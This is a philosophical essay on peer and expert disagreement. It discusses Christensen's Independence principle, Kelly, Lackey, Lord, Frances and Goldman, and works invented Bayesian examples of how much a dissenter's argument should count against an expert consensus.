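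In both tests you have a proof that the answer is 15 and a statistic that suggests 0.2. If you simply weighed one against the other, the proof would win both times, since no statistic can outweigh a proof. Yet it wins only in the first. Christensen concludes that in the second test you have to set the proof at least partly aside while you judge how likely you were to get it right. Kelly's appeal to total evidence therefore seems to need something like Independence in order to give the right answer. (Someone who thinks the drugged student should stay certain can escape this argument, but would have to say the same about the doctor.)

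### Comparing explanations

From cases like these, Christensen drew two principles in 2007, which he admits are rough:

1. Assess the possible explanations of the disagreement without relying on your reasoning about the disputed matter.
2. To the extent that your own error then explains the disagreement as well as the other person's error does, move your belief towards hers.

On the conciliationist view, how far you should move toward the other person's opinion depends on how the possible explanations of the disagreement compare. But these explanations can be as unspecific as "I slipped" and "she slipped".

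Sometimes the comparison favours you. If a friend is sure that her child is the best violinist in the school, and you disagree after hearing the child play, you can explain the disagreement by her pride as a parent. You knew that parents overrate their children before you had any opinion about this one.

Starting out very confident is not enough to justify dismissing a disagreement. Christensen imagines a lottery with a million tickets, each printed with three six-digit numbers that the holder must add up. You add the numbers on your friend's ticket and find that the sum doesn't match the winning number. You were already 99.9999% sure that she had lost. Then she adds the numbers herself and announces that she has won. Unless she is joking, your confidence should fall a lot, since one of you has added wrong and it could as easily be you.

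As the last section described, Kelly thinks you can more or less ignore a friend who says that each diner owes $450, more than the whole bill. Christensen agrees, but he bases this on your method rather than on how obviously wrong $450 is. You have compared the answer with the total, which is much safer than mental arithmetic, and nothing suggests that she has. He then tries to remove this difference in method with another case. Suppose you and a friend can both "see" whether an eight-digit number is prime, as some people with savant syndrome reportedly can, and you are both very rarely wrong. A number looks prime to you but not to her. Christensen thinks you should doubt your answer, even though it looks as obvious as ever.

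Peter van Inwagen guessed that he had an insight other philosophers lacked. This guess fails the first principle because, as Christensen objects, van Inwagen gave no reason for it apart from the disagreement itself.

### How did Jocko get it right?

In 2026, Christensen made the point with another example, in which Jocko is a philosopher with strong opinions on many controversial issues. For each opinion, he knows of colleagues at least as well trained who reject it. He believes he got right what they got wrong, so he should wonder how he managed to.

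David Bourget found that philosophers' answers to a 2020 survey did not cluster into two or three large schools, so Jocko can't suppose that he was just lucky enough to be educated in the right one. Two philosophers picked at random would probably disagree on about half of the survey's 100 questions. So if Jocko is right about most of the issues on which he has strong opinions, he must be extremely lucky or exceptionally talented. Christensen thinks it would be immodest of Jocko to be confident that he is either, and incoherent to stay confident in his opinions without being confident that he is one or the other.

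The argument depends heavily on how many opinions Jocko has. If ten unrelated yes-or-no questions each divided the profession in half, only about one philosopher in a thousand would be right on all ten. On a single such question, half the profession is right, so Jocko would need no special luck to be among them, though he would still need a reason to think he was. Someone who rejects a consensus can face the question over a single opinion, because she claims to be right where most specialists are wrong.

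She could answer that she has read a document they haven't seen. Pointing to their bias would not be enough, for the reason Hanson gave.

### Careful Checking

Independence seems to give the wrong answer when someone has excellent reason to be confident. Christensen tests it on a case he calls Careful Checking, adapted from examples by Jennifer Lackey, Ernest Sosa and Bryan Frances. You are splitting the bill again, but this time you work it out on paper, check the result, and repeat it several ways on a calculator you know to be reliable. You get $43 every time. Your friend has also been writing down numbers and pressing buttons. She says she repeatedly got $45, worked slowly and felt clear-headed.

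Most people think you may stay almost as confident as before and suspect that something is wrong with your friend. Yet before she spoke, you had no reason to think her less reliable than you. Sosa says that in such a case, the disagreement itself is his only reason for demoting his opponent. Lackey concludes that conciliationists should give up Independence.

Christensen largely shares the intuition, but he thinks you can justify your confidence without relying on your sum. A competent, clear-headed person who checks this thoroughly will almost never get the same wrong answer every time, so two such people will almost never sincerely report different answers. You and your friend have reported different answers, so probably one of you was not really checking, was not clear-headed or is not sincere. One of you might be drunk, having a psychotic episode, lying for a psychology experiment or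 teasing. You can rule out most of these for yourself, because you know that you aren't joking, were paying attention and don't remember taking any drugs. You can't be nearly so sure of these things about her, so she is more likely to be the one at fault.

Lackey calls what you know about your own condition *personal information*. Christensen points out that this reasoning never mentions $43, and that you could have gone through it before the bill arrived. It uses facts about how you reasoned, but it doesn't assume that you reasoned correctly.

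You have the same personal information in Mental Math, though, and it hardly helps there. Suppose, for illustration, that one diner in ten thousand is drunk, joking or otherwise not really trying, and that what you know about yourself lowers this chance to one in a million in your case. Suppose also that anyone doing the sum mentally makes an ordinary slip one time in twenty. If you and your friend disagree and one of you is right, the chance that she is wrong is about 50.05%, because nearly all such disagreements come from ordinary slips, which you cannot rule out for yourself. If careful checking reduces ordinary slips to one in a million, she has 101 chances in a million of being wrong and you have 2, so you can be about 98% sure that the mistake is hers.

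Christensen treats the most extreme examples in the same way. If your friend insists that 2 + 2 = 5, or that the two of you are alone at a table where you can see a third person, she is far more likely to be teasing you than seriously disagreeing.

This does little to help most dissenters. Christensen notes that people virtually never disagree about beliefs as secure as these, whereas ordinary errors are common in controversies. Velikovsky's reader can know from personal information that he is sober and sincere, but not that he understands ancient chronology. It is also unlikely that the several hundred historians who disagree with him are joking.

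### Knowing that someone erred without knowing how

In Careful Checking you have *Standing*, because your reason to think you are more likely to be right is independent of the dispute. But you have no *Explanation* of your friend's error, because you don't know what is wrong with her. Conciliationists who accept Independence will generally require a dissenter to have Standing if she is to remain confident against people she has good reason to trust, but they need not require an Explanation as well.

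Even explaining the other person's mistake may not justify dismissing their view, but Michael Arsenault and Zachary Irving argue that Independence fails for trick questions. Suppose you are taking a maths test that sometimes includes decoys, wrong answers that look right at first. You nearly choose C, notice that it counts a 2 twice, and choose A. Your friend, who is just as good at these tests, chooses C. Arsenault and Irving say you may dismiss her answer by relying on your own mathematics, because it explains her mistake.

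Christensen changes the test so that it has as many double decoys (correct answers that look like decoys) as ordinary ones. In past disagreements of this kind, your friend has been right as often as you. You can still explain her answer by saying that she counted the 2 twice, but you can no longer dismiss it. So you were entitled to dismiss her answer on the original test because people who think they have spotted an ordinary decoy are usually right, not because you could explain her mistake.

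In another of his cases, you and your friend can each point to the exact place where the other forgot to carry a 1, and the two of you have been right equally often in such disputes. Neither of you may dismiss the other, even though each has a detailed explanation of the other's error.

Christensen therefore distinguishes why I may disregard your opinion from why you got the answer wrong, which people often confuse. Once I have independent grounds for disregarding your opinion, I can use my original reasoning to say where you went wrong, but I can't use that reasoning to establish those grounds. A dissenter who says "the experts all commit this fallacy" may have a specific explanation that depends entirely on the argument in dispute. The explanation about proud parents is better because it doesn't depend on the disputed argument.

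### Strangers

Sometimes you have no independent evidence about a dissenter. Christensen imagines meeting a man in an aluminium foil hat who says that nearly everyone is deluded. The man claims that Elvis, whose image appeared in his waffle that morning, told him that only people in foil hats can think straight. He disputes so many of your beliefs that, if you set them all aside, you have almost nothing left to assess him with.

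A strict rule would require you to lose confidence unless you had an independent reason to think yourself more reliable than the man in the hat. Under that rule, you would have to give up almost everything you believe. Christensen prefers a milder rule, under which you should lose confidence to the extent that you have good independent reason to think the other person is as well informed as you are and as likely to reason correctly. You have no such reason to think this of the man in the hat, so the milder rule doesn't require you to lose confidence.

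The difference matters to dissenters because the milder rule requires them to prove their standing only when there is good evidence that the people on the other side are reliable. Specialists in an established science can usually point to their training and successful predictions as such evidence. A dissenter would face much less pressure in a field with neither.

Christensen also answers an example of Kelly's, in which a fellow student disagrees with you about one claim after another until you reasonably conclude that the fault is his. Christensen models this with almanacs. Suppose 99% of almanacs are right 98% of the time, and the other 1%, published by the Acme company, are right only 1% of the time. You are sure that yours is not an Acme, and a stranger's almanac contradicts it on one yes-or-no fact. If errors in different almanacs are independent, your confidence in your almanac's answer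 should fall from 98% to about 60%. But if the stranger's almanac contradicts yours on seventeen facts in a row, his is almost certainly an Acme, and you can go back to trusting yours, even on the first fact.

A crank who disagrees with historians about everything might claim that this describes his case, since one side must be hopeless and he is sure that it isn't his. But suppose three strangers with unrelated almanacs all contradict his. The chance that all three picked up an Acme is one in a million, so he would need to be extraordinarily sure of his own almanac to trust it over theirs.

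### Kelly's objection, and calibration

Kelly objected that conciliationism implies that two people who both misread the evidence and then split the difference end up with a reasonable belief. Christensen denies this, because conciliationism only covers how to respond to one piece of evidence, the other person's opinion. Someone can respond correctly to that opinion and still have an irrational belief because she misjudged the rest of the evidence. His view also doesn't require averaging. If you have a credence of 0.92 and learn that a peer independently reached 0.91, he thinks you should become more confident, because her opinion suggests that you didn't make a mistake.

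Suppose Right and Wrong have the same evidence, which supports 0.2, but Right starts at 0.2 and Wrong at 0.8. Kelly asks Christensen how one can be more rational than the other if both end at 0.5. Christensen answers that the same facts can bear differently on different people. If you may have taken a drug that ruins people's algebra, you have a reason to doubt your solution to a problem, but other people who solve it have no such reason to doubt theirs. Similarly, Right can check his reasoning against Wrong's opinion but not against his own, so he should move to 0.5. Wrong has a further reason to come down, because the original evidence never supported 0.8. A third person who read the evidence correctly and then heard from both should end up below 0.5, which is where Kelly wanted Right to be.

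A dissenter therefore should not count her own opinion as extra evidence for her side, because she has already counted the reasoning behind it.

Some philosophers state the conciliationist idea as a rule of *calibration*, on which your credence should match how reliable you expect to be. Bradley (2025), in *Higher-Order Evidence and Normative Contextualism*, distinguishes two versions. Suppose a tired doctor expects to be right 80% of the time and concludes that a patient has disease A, when the chart really supports disease B. On *judgment-calibrationism*, she should have 0.8 credence in A, because that is what she concluded, while on *evidence-calibrationism* she should have 0.8 credence in B, because that is what the evidence supports. The first version is open to Kelly's complaint, since it counts her as rational even though she misread the chart. The second avoids the complaint, but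 she can apparently follow it only if she can tell what the chart supports. If she can, it is unclear why she should discount her conclusion at all.

Bradley proposes that both versions are true, and the right-reasons view as well, in different senses of "ought". He gives the example of Bernard, who has good reason to think that his glass contains gin when it contains petrol. In one sense Bernard ought to drink it, and in another he ought not. Likewise, the right-reasons view gives the standard for reasoning faultlessly from first-order evidence, while the calibration rules apply to people deliberating about what to believe. If Bradley is right, the steadfast view is true in a sense that gives little help to someone wondering whether to trust her argument. She would first have to know that she had reasoned faultlessly, which the experts' disagreement gives her reason to doubt.

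### Lord's obituary for Independence

Errol Lord thinks that Independence is false even when it leads to the right conclusion. In an example from *From Independence to Conciliationism* (Lord 2013), a woman named Adams used to live in your apartment and still gets mail there, so Priscilla, who sorts the mail, believes that Adams lives with you. You can obviously ignore Priscilla's opinion. A defender of Independence can allow this because you have more evidence than she does, but can't let you cite the evidence itself, for example that only you and your roommate live there. Lord finds this bizarre. He imagines a referee who stays silent while you say that you have more evidence, then blows a whistle when you say what it is.

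Christensen replies that you may mention the evidence once you have independent grounds for disregarding Priscilla. To find out whether the evidence or the independent grounds justify disregarding her, he considers a case without independent grounds, in which two forecasters with equal records and the same data disagree about whether it will rain. If citing the evidence were enough to dismiss Priscilla, citing the weather data should be enough for one forecaster to dismiss the other, but it isn't. He adds that if Independence were false, it should be easy to find cases in which someone may dismiss a dissenter without independent grounds.

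Lord comes closest with the example of a roommate, Mark, who has seen everything you have seen and still thinks that Adams lives in your apartment. Lord says that you may dismiss Mark's view because your evidence is overwhelming, even after you learn that he is sane. A conciliationist would have to say that the more certain you became that Mark was sane, sincere and fully informed, the more you should doubt yourself. This may be less absurd than it sounds, since it would be reasonable to search the apartment if such a roommate insisted that a third person lived there.

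Even if Lord is right about Mark, his argument offers little support to someone who disagrees with experts. Lord agrees that it is clearly irrational to dismiss one's epistemic superiors just by citing one's own conclusion. He also says that he has not refuted conciliationism, only the attempt to derive it from Independence.

### Which reasoning to set aside

Christensen suspects that the biggest threat to Independence is the difficulty of stating it precisely. In Mental Math, setting aside only your answer of $43 would not be enough, because you could still argue that the share before rounding is $42.72, so $45 must be wrong. But if you set aside everything that supports your answer, directly or indirectly, you might have nothing left to judge your friend by. Christensen tentatively suggests setting aside only the steps in dispute. If your friend agrees about the $42.72 but insists that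 it rounds up to $45, you may rely on everything up to that point. This is harder to apply to economics or philosophy, where people who disagree about a conclusion often disagree about much of what supports it.

Han van Wietmarschen suggests a narrower limit for some disagreements, under which you set aside only the particular reasoning you went through. Your evidence could then still support your original answer, but he thinks you should suspend judgment anyway, because you reached that answer by reasoning that is now in doubt. Christensen replies that higher-order evidence often casts doubt on any reasoning a person might do on the subject. Aisha, the pilot, has reason to distrust her fuel calculation before she starts it, and she would have the same reason to distrust a second one at the same altitude. Someone who knows before opening a book that the specialists reject its conclusion is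 in a similar position, and rereading it will not change that much.

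## How much expert disagreement should count: a worked calculation

Kelly's total evidence view and Christensen's principles don't quantify how much expert disagreement should count. A dissenter can calculate this with probability theory if she knows how often arguments convince her when their conclusions are false and how often the experts reject something true. Hardly anyone knows these rates, but made-up rates can still show how much an explanation of the experts' error would strengthen her case and when she could do without one.

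A *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly evidence favours a claim. It is the probability of getting the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. If a smoke alarm goes off in 90% of fires and on 1% of evenings without one, the alarm going off has a likelihood ratio of 90 in favour of a fire. A ratio of 1 means the evidence favours neither side, and a ratio below 1 means it counts against the claim.

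### An invented example

A reader starts with a credence of 0.5 in a claim *P*. She reads an argument for *P* and finds it convincing, which would happen with probability 0.8 if *P* were true and 0.2 if *P* were false. Then she learns that the experts reject *P*, which they would do with probability 0.1 if *P* were true and 0.9 if *P* were false. The numbers are invented, and for now the calculation treats the experts' verdict as a single piece of evidence.

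Suppose also that the two signals are *independent given the truth*. In other words, once we fix whether *P* is true, her being convinced tells us nothing more about whether the experts will reject it. Let *A* be the fact that the argument convinced her and *D* the fact that the experts deny *P*. Then

$$\frac{\Pr(P\mid A,D)}{\Pr(\neg P\mid A,D)}=\frac{\Pr(P)}{\Pr(\neg P)}\times\frac{\Pr(A\mid P)}{\Pr(A\mid\neg P)}\times\frac{\Pr(D\mid P)}{\Pr(D\mid\neg P)}$$

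Her starting odds are 1, the argument multiplies them by 4, and the experts multiply them by 1/9. That gives odds of 4 to 9, or a credence of 0.31. The argument alone would have raised her credence to 0.8, and the experts alone would have lowered it to 0.1.

Two assumptions in the example favour her. The first is her starting credence of 0.5, which is high for a theory like Velikovsky's. If she had started at 0.1, she would end at 0.05, though if the 0.1 already reflected the specialists' rejection, she would be counting that rejection twice. The second is the independence assumption. If *P* is true and the argument for it is clear enough to convince an outsider, it should have convinced most specialists who saw it, so their rejection would be even less likely. With a starting credence of 0.5, lowering the probability that they would reject *P* if it were true from 0.1 to 0.02 reduces her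 final credence to 0.08.

### What an explanation of error is worth

Now suppose she knows that specialists who accept *P* lose their funding, and that this makes the experts reject *P* with probability 0.6 even if it is true. They would still reject it with probability 0.9 if it were false. The ratio for their verdict is now 0.6/0.9, or 2/3, and her credence comes out at 0.73. She learns little from their rejection because they would probably have rejected *P* even if it were true.

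If she only suspects this distortion, and gives it a probability of 0.3, the chance that the experts would reject a true *P* is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.25. Her credence is then 0.53, so a fairly vague suspicion raises it about half as much as a known distortion would.

She also wouldn't need to explain why the experts are wrong if she had a near-proof, an argument that would convince her with probability 0.99 if *P* were true and 0.01 if it were false.

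| The reader's situation | Ratio for the argument | Ratio for the experts' verdict | Credence in *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation of error | 4 | 1/9 | 0.31 |
| Distortion with probability 0.3 | 4 | 5/18 | 0.53 |
| Known distortion | 4 | 2/3 | 0.73 |
| Near-proof, no distortion | 99 | 1/9 | 0.92 |

An explanation of why the experts are wrong is therefore useful but not strictly necessary. But the near-proof has to meet a very high standard, because the 0.01 means that if *P* were false, an argument would convince her this thoroughly only one time in a hundred. Feeling certain doesn't show that the chance is that low, and how well people judge arguments is an empirical question.

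Explaining the experts' error also never supports *P* directly. Even if she found that they reject every claim of this kind, true or false, her probability would only return to the 0.8 that the argument gave her. If she knew of this distortion but had no argument, her probability would be 0.4.

Sometimes a reader can get a rough measure of a distortion from outside the dispute. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Studies paid for by nonprofit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, and studies paid for by drug companies only 5% of the time. A patient who knows this can discount a company's favourable study without having any view about the drug. (She shouldn't attribute the whole gap to bias, since companies may choose to study their more promising drugs.)

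### May the argument count against the experts?

When the reader only suspects a distortion, she starts by giving it a probability of 0.3. The experts' rejection of *P* raises this to 0.39, because experts reject more claims when there is a distortion. Adding the argument raises it to 0.52. The argument doesn't mention funding, but it makes *P* more probable, and experts seldom reject a true claim unless there is a distortion.

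Steadfasters call this a legitimate inference. Conciliationists call it begging the question, since it seems to violate Independence.

The arithmetic resolves some of this quarrel. She reached 0.53 for *P* by using her original 0.3 for the distortion, and her new figure of 0.52 for the distortion is a by-product of that calculation. If she redid the calculation with 0.52 in place of 0.3, she would get 0.62 for *P*, but this would be a mistake because it would count the argument twice.

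The real dispute is about the 4, the ratio for the argument. It comes from her reliability as a judge of arguments, which she could have estimated before opening the book. This fits a conciliationist rule from Adam Elga, which Brian Weatherson quotes in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?* (2009). Under this rule, when an adviser disagrees with you, your probability of being right should be the one you would have given for such circumstances before "thinking through the disputed issue". Our reader could have said in advance that if the argument convinced her and the experts rejected *P*, she would give 0.53 to *P* and 0.52 to the distortion. So a conciliationist can accept even the 0.52. As in Careful Checking, that figure relies on her having reached a conclusion, without assuming that the conclusion is right.

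A steadfaster will answer that her evidence includes the argument itself, not only the fact that it convinced her. If it really is a near-proof and she has followed it correctly, she may use 99, even though her general reliability would justify only 4. *P* then rises to 0.96 and the distortion to 0.71.

The choice between them depends on an assumption Weatherson identifies about *screening off*, as when an insurer who knows how a teenager drives learns nothing more from her age. When someone has judged her evidence, her judgment might be evidence too. Counting both looks like double counting, so perhaps one screens off the other. If her judgment screens off the evidence, she can no longer use the argument itself to give the experts less weight, and only the 4 is left. If the evidence screens off her judgment, she can use the argument at its true strength.

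Weatherson argues that judgments do not screen evidence, and that Elga's view fails unless they do. Even if Weatherson is correct, a reader who can't tell whether she is in Right's or Wrong's position in Kelly's case has good reason to use the 4.

### One expert or several hundred

So far the experts' verdict has counted as one signal. Suppose that it came from one expert, and that a second, equally reliable expert studies the question independently and also rejects *P*. The odds of *P* fall by another factor of nine, which lowers the reader's probability from 0.31 to 0.05. If the second expert merely copies the first, the reader's probability stays at 0.31. A reader with a near-proof of *P* would be at 0.92 after one expert rejects it, 0.55 after two independent experts do and 0.12 after three. With numbers like these, a handful of independent experts can outweigh almost any argument, so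 how independent they are matters a great deal.

Goldman shows how to calculate what a second expert adds. If *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the two experts' rejections of *P*, their combined ratio is

$$\frac{\Pr(D_1,D_2\mid P)}{\Pr(D_1,D_2\mid\neg P)}=\frac{\Pr(D_1\mid P)}{\Pr(D_1\mid\neg P)}\times\frac{\Pr(D_2\mid D_1,P)}{\Pr(D_2\mid D_1,\neg P)}$$

The last fraction is the second expert's contribution. If she blindly follows the first expert, she is certain to agree with him whether he is right or wrong, so the fraction is 1 and her agreement adds no evidence. Goldman points out that she could agree with him only 80% of the time, or 40%, and still add nothing, as long as she was just as likely to agree when he was wrong as when he was right. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

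The second expert's rejection of *P* adds evidence only if she is more likely to join the first in rejecting *P* when *P* is false than when it is true. She could run her own experiment, or she could listen to the first expert's reasons, look for objections he never considered, and find that they fail. A student who tests her teacher's view in this way adds evidence, even though she got the view from him. Her rejection can also be partly independent. If the second expert in our example copies the first expert half the time and otherwise judges for herself, the reader's confidence in *P* ends at 0.20.

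The philosopher John Pollock suggested that a layperson who knows nothing about how the experts influenced one another may treat them as independent until she learns otherwise. Goldman, who reports this suggestion, rejects it because people who work in the same field are often influenced by the same third person. But he thinks she can usually presume some independence among scientists, since they can be expected to criticize one another.

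Goldman concludes that a layperson often has no good reason to side with the larger group of experts. If creationists came to outnumber evolutionary scientists, he would not think their numbers made creationism more credible, because he believes they rely more heavily on a few opinion leaders. But he mostly discusses divided fields. He allows that numbers may decide the question when nearly all the experts agree and are somewhat independent of one another, and most people who dissent from a consensus are in that situation.

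David Coady objects in *When experts disagree* (2006) that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions does not hold in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Goldman's calculation takes the guru's reliability as given. But if the reader doesn't know how reliable the guru is, and his followers are good at choosing whom to follow, their choice is evidence that he is worth listening to.

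Experts can also be dependent without copying anyone. Suppose the reader gives a probability of 0.3 to a distortion that would affect the whole field, and two experts who have never met both reject *P*. Her credence should fall from 0.53 to 0.36. If each expert were instead subject to a separate distortion, it should fall to 0.24, because a distortion in one would not make a distortion in the other more likely. An explanation that covers the whole field therefore lets a dissenter keep more confidence in *P* than separate explanations for each expert would. As Goldman notes, field-wide biases are also harder for an outsider to detect.

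### Does the argument screen off the experts?

All this assumes that the experts' verdict still matters to someone who has read the argument. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, argues that it often matters little. Arthur hears a surprising claim about rocks from Barry, a famous geologist, and another from Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent. Knowing only this, he assigns a probability of 0.9 to Barry's claim and 0.1 to Charles's. Once both have made equally good, full technical cases, Barry's advantage nearly vanishes. But if David has argued well for a claim about physics and Ernie has argued badly for another, David keeps his advantage when Arthur learns that they have the same credentials.

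Yudkowsky explains this with a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night. While it runs, the sidewalk is slippery 90% of the time. If you know only that it is night, you should give 0.09 to the sidewalk's being slippery. If you know that the sprinkler is on, you should give it 0.9, and it makes no difference whether you also know that it is night. He thinks experts' opinions are connected to the truth by a similar chain. True claims tend to have good arguments in their favour, and those arguments persuade the experts. Once you know the argument, the experts' opinion has nothing left to tell you:

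$$\Pr(P\mid \text{argument},\text{expert})=\Pr(P\mid\text{argument})$$

Our reader can't use this equation to justify ignoring the experts and staying at 0.8, because it applies to someone who knows how good the argument is, and she knows only that it convinced her. Suppose that *P* is true exactly when the argument is sound. Someone who could see for certain that it was sound could ignore the experts. Our reader can't, so their rejection is still evidence that she has missed a flaw, and she should drop to 0.31.

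Yudkowsky himself says that Arthur must know enough to follow the technical arguments, or else they are "just impressive noises". But people often think they know enough when they don't, and a commenter writing seventeen years later says that popular cranks take advantage of this. An earlier comment, apparently Yudkowsky's own, makes an exception of global warming, because so many observations bear on it that a person who tries to check them all will do even worse than one who tries to decide which authority to trust.

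Another commenter on *Argument Screens Off Authority* objects that he could argue just as plausibly that authority screens off evidence. If an expert has considered everything you know, and has weighed it better than you can, perhaps your own assessment adds nothing to hers. We can't simply adopt this as a general rule. According to *A puzzle about experts, evidential screening-off and conditionalization*, it has highly unintuitive consequences in some cases, but rejecting it means giving up either deference to experts or the usual Bayesian way of updating.

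Yudkowsky's equation works best where the evidence is easy to interpret. Willard-Kyle (2014), in *Rational Uniqueness and Religious Disagreement*, imagines a case like this. You and I are estimating the share of black marbles in an urn. We both see a third person draw four black marbles and one red. I then privately draw two black and three red, while you privately draw four black and one red. I estimate 60% and you estimate 80%. If we split the difference at 70%, we count the shared marbles twice. We have seen fifteen marbles between us, ten of them black, so we should both say about 67%. If I had seen all of your marbles, I would have learned nothing from your estimate.

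When people share evidence, their agreement can be a reason for doubt. Suppose the five shared marbles are all black, and each of us privately draws one black and four red. We both estimate 60%. But when I hear your estimate, I can work out that you also drew four red marbles. Together we have seen 7 black marbles out of 15, so I should lower my estimate to about 47%. Similarly, two people impressed by the same book may agree only because of the book, even if everything else each of them knows points the other way.

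Willard-Kyle concludes that a peer with exactly the same evidence gives me no direct evidence about the claim. That is plausible for counting marbles, which people rarely get wrong. But he grants that if I calculate $43 from a bill and three equally reliable friends independently get $45 from the same bill, I should seriously doubt my answer.

The equation can also fail when the experts have reasons that the argument leaves out, even if the reader has judged the argument correctly. Yudkowsky concedes that good authorities are more likely to know of counterevidence, and that their judgment of a step may rest on thirty years of experience that the reader can't reproduce. He treats this as a slight advantage, but the first commenter on his post suggests that it is often a large one, since the arguments people state may be only a small part of what convinced them.

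Roche, in *Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off*, gives an everyday example. The head of your department has emailed to say that a meeting is at 4:30 tomorrow, but a trusted colleague is confident that it is at 3:30 today. You don't know why he thinks so, but he may have heard that the time had changed or that the email had a typo, so you should take 3:30 today more seriously than before. You can learn something from his opinion even if you read the email correctly.

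However, a sign that someone has evidence for a claim is not always evidence for the claim. Roche discusses a counterexample from Branden Fitelson, in which John has seen a card drawn from an ordinary deck. If you learn that the card is black, it becomes more likely that John has seen the ace of spades, which would be excellent evidence that the card is an ace. But the chance that it is an ace stays at 1 in 13, because if John has not seen the ace of spades, a black card is less likely than usual to be an ace. An expert's opinion could mislead you in a similar way if her employer paid her specifically to deny true claims. When she had no good reason to deny a claim, her denial would then suggest that it was true.

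Without such an arrangement, the experts' rejection of *P* suggests that they have reasons against it. A reader who has studied only the case for *P* has not seen those reasons, so nothing she has read can screen them off. Scott Alexander was in that position after reading Velikovsky but before reading any of the replies.

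## When the experts know more than the dissenter

A layperson who disagrees with an expert is probably the one who is wrong, whereas two peers who disagree are equally likely to be wrong. Suppose a baseball fan answers 80% of questions correctly and a historian answers 90% correctly. If they give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, the fan has only a 31% chance of being right. If two such historians independently disagree with him, his chance falls below 5%.

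This makes Kelly's early defence of standing firm harder to use. He said that a peer need only assume she has done better on this occasion. A weak chess player sometimes beats a strong one, but she can't assume before looking at the board that she will win this game.

In *The Reflective Epistemic Renegade*, Frances thinks disagreement with superiors is more common than disagreement with peers. He cannot name an exact peer on any interesting philosophical question, because no two philosophers have read quite the same literature, but he can easily name superiors. David Lewis, for example, knew far more metaphysics than Frances and had thought about it for longer, and Frances still disagreed with him.

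### The renegade

Frances calls someone who knowingly disagrees with acknowledged superiors a *reflective epistemic renegade*. A superior, in his sense, must be more intelligent and better informed than the renegade, have studied the question for longer, and be no more biased. She must also have fairly evaluated all the significant evidence the renegade has.

In Frances's most extreme case, a philosopher studies a claim and comes to believe it without knowing what most of the profession thinks. He then reads a poll in which 98 of the 100 people he recognizes as his superiors on the subject reject the claim, as do 392 of the 400 who are neither above nor below him. Frances says the philosopher would be foolish to keep the belief, even if he had reasoned perfectly and the 98 had all blundered. The poll is excellent evidence that he has missed or underrated something powerful against the claim.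 This conclusion contradicts the right-reasons view but is compatible with Kelly's later view.

Frances concludes that renegades are usually blameworthy for keeping their beliefs. (The offence is minor. He compares it to denting a parked car on a snowy side street and driving off.) He allows four possible exceptions:

- The superiors' whole case rests on one assumption, and they admit they have nothing to say in its defence.
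- Other superiors agree with the renegade, and they outnumber the ones who don't by something like ten to one.
- The renegade supposes that this superior slipped this time, and has never considered what follows if she says so every time.
- The renegade used an extremely reliable method, such as careful long division on paper.

Few dissenters from a consensus can use these. The second requires most experts to be on their side. The third is fragile, as Frances admits. Someone who says that Lewis made a mistake on each of five questions has the same problem as Christensen's Jocko, since she would have to be very lucky or exceptionally talented to be right each time. The fourth is Christensen's Careful Checking again, and controversial questions seldom have a method that reliable.

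A dissenter with a new argument has a better reply, based on Frances's own definition of a superior. If the experts have never seen her argument, they have not evaluated all her evidence, so they are not her superiors in his sense. Frances accepts this, but he adds that the inventor of a new argument rarely has much reason to think it is good until other specialists have tested it. That seems right for most new arguments. She can still investigate whether the experts have considered her argument or anything close to it.

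### Three ways to keep a minority belief

In *Is it Rational to Reject Expert Consensus?*, Frances asks what people actually do when they discover that specialists reject their view. He imagines a dietician whose professionally acceptable research convinces her that the chocolate in most candy bars causes schizophrenia. She learns from a survey that 18% of dieticians agree with her and 71% disagree. She might ignore the survey, make the Moorean move of trusting her belief over any argument against it, or explain the survey away.

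Ignoring it is a mistake, because it is strong evidence that the available considerations go against her. The Moorean move fails too, because her belief isn't nearly secure enough for it. So she needs an explanation, and Frances lists five that people commonly give:

1. She has conclusive evidence that most of the others lack or have misjudged, or that misleading evidence has hidden from them.
2. The very best experts on the question agree with her.
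3. The experts who seem to disagree don't really do so.
4. A bias or selection effect has badly warped the field's judgment.
5. On this one question, she is the superior of nearly all the experts who reject her view.

Only some of these explain why the experts went wrong. In the second and third, she denies that the best experts, or any experts, really disagree with her, and in the fifth she claims *Standing*.

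Frances argues that each explanation is rarely true and that people rarely have good reason to believe it, but he finds exceptions. Epistemicism, the view that vague words such as "bald" have sharp but unknowable boundaries, is arguably more popular among the leading specialists on vagueness than among specialists generally. A dissenter may also have strong but misleading evidence that she is better placed than the experts to judge, and can then reasonably keep her belief.

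He distinguishes whether it is reasonable to keep a belief from whether the belief itself is reasonable. Arif hears a bump at night and decides, for no good reason, that there is an intruder either upstairs or downstairs. He searches upstairs and finds nobody. He can now reasonably infer that the intruder is downstairs, even though his belief in an intruder was unreasonable. In the same way, a dissenter who already believed she had conclusive evidence can reasonably use that belief to dismiss the survey. If she had no good reason for the belief, her dissent is still unreasonable.

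The argument is weak in its claims about frequency. Frances says he has no argument that people rarely have good evidence of a field-wide bias, and he bases his claim that dissenters are rarely the experts' superiors on his own experience of philosophy. Even if he is right about most dissenters, a particular dissenter may have evidence that her case is unusual. But she needs that evidence, and her confidence in her argument isn't such evidence, since nearly all the other dissenters are confident too.

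### Preemption

Frances gives a dissenter's argument some weight, even if the experts usually outweigh it, but on a stricter view it has none. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the idea behind this view for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski extended it to belief. On this view, an authority's testimony gives a person a *preemptive* reason, which replaces her other reasons (Lackey 2018, *Experts and Peer Disagreement*). For example, a driver who accepts the authority of the law stops at a red light without weighing the law against her hurry, because her hurry has no bearing on what she should do.

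In the earlier calculation, preemption would lower the ratio for the reader's argument from 4 to 1. Her credence in *P* would then be 0.1, instead of the 0.31 she reached by weighing the argument against the experts. With the near-proof, her credence would fall further, from 0.92 to 0.1.

Raz defends preemption by comparing track records. Suppose I make up my own mind first, then give the authority's answer some extra weight. Sometimes this changes my answer, and then I do as well as the authority. But sometimes I still overrule it, and in those cases I make mistakes at my old, higher rate. Zagzebski adds experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People try to match the pattern, guessing green 75% of the time, and are right only about 62% of the time.

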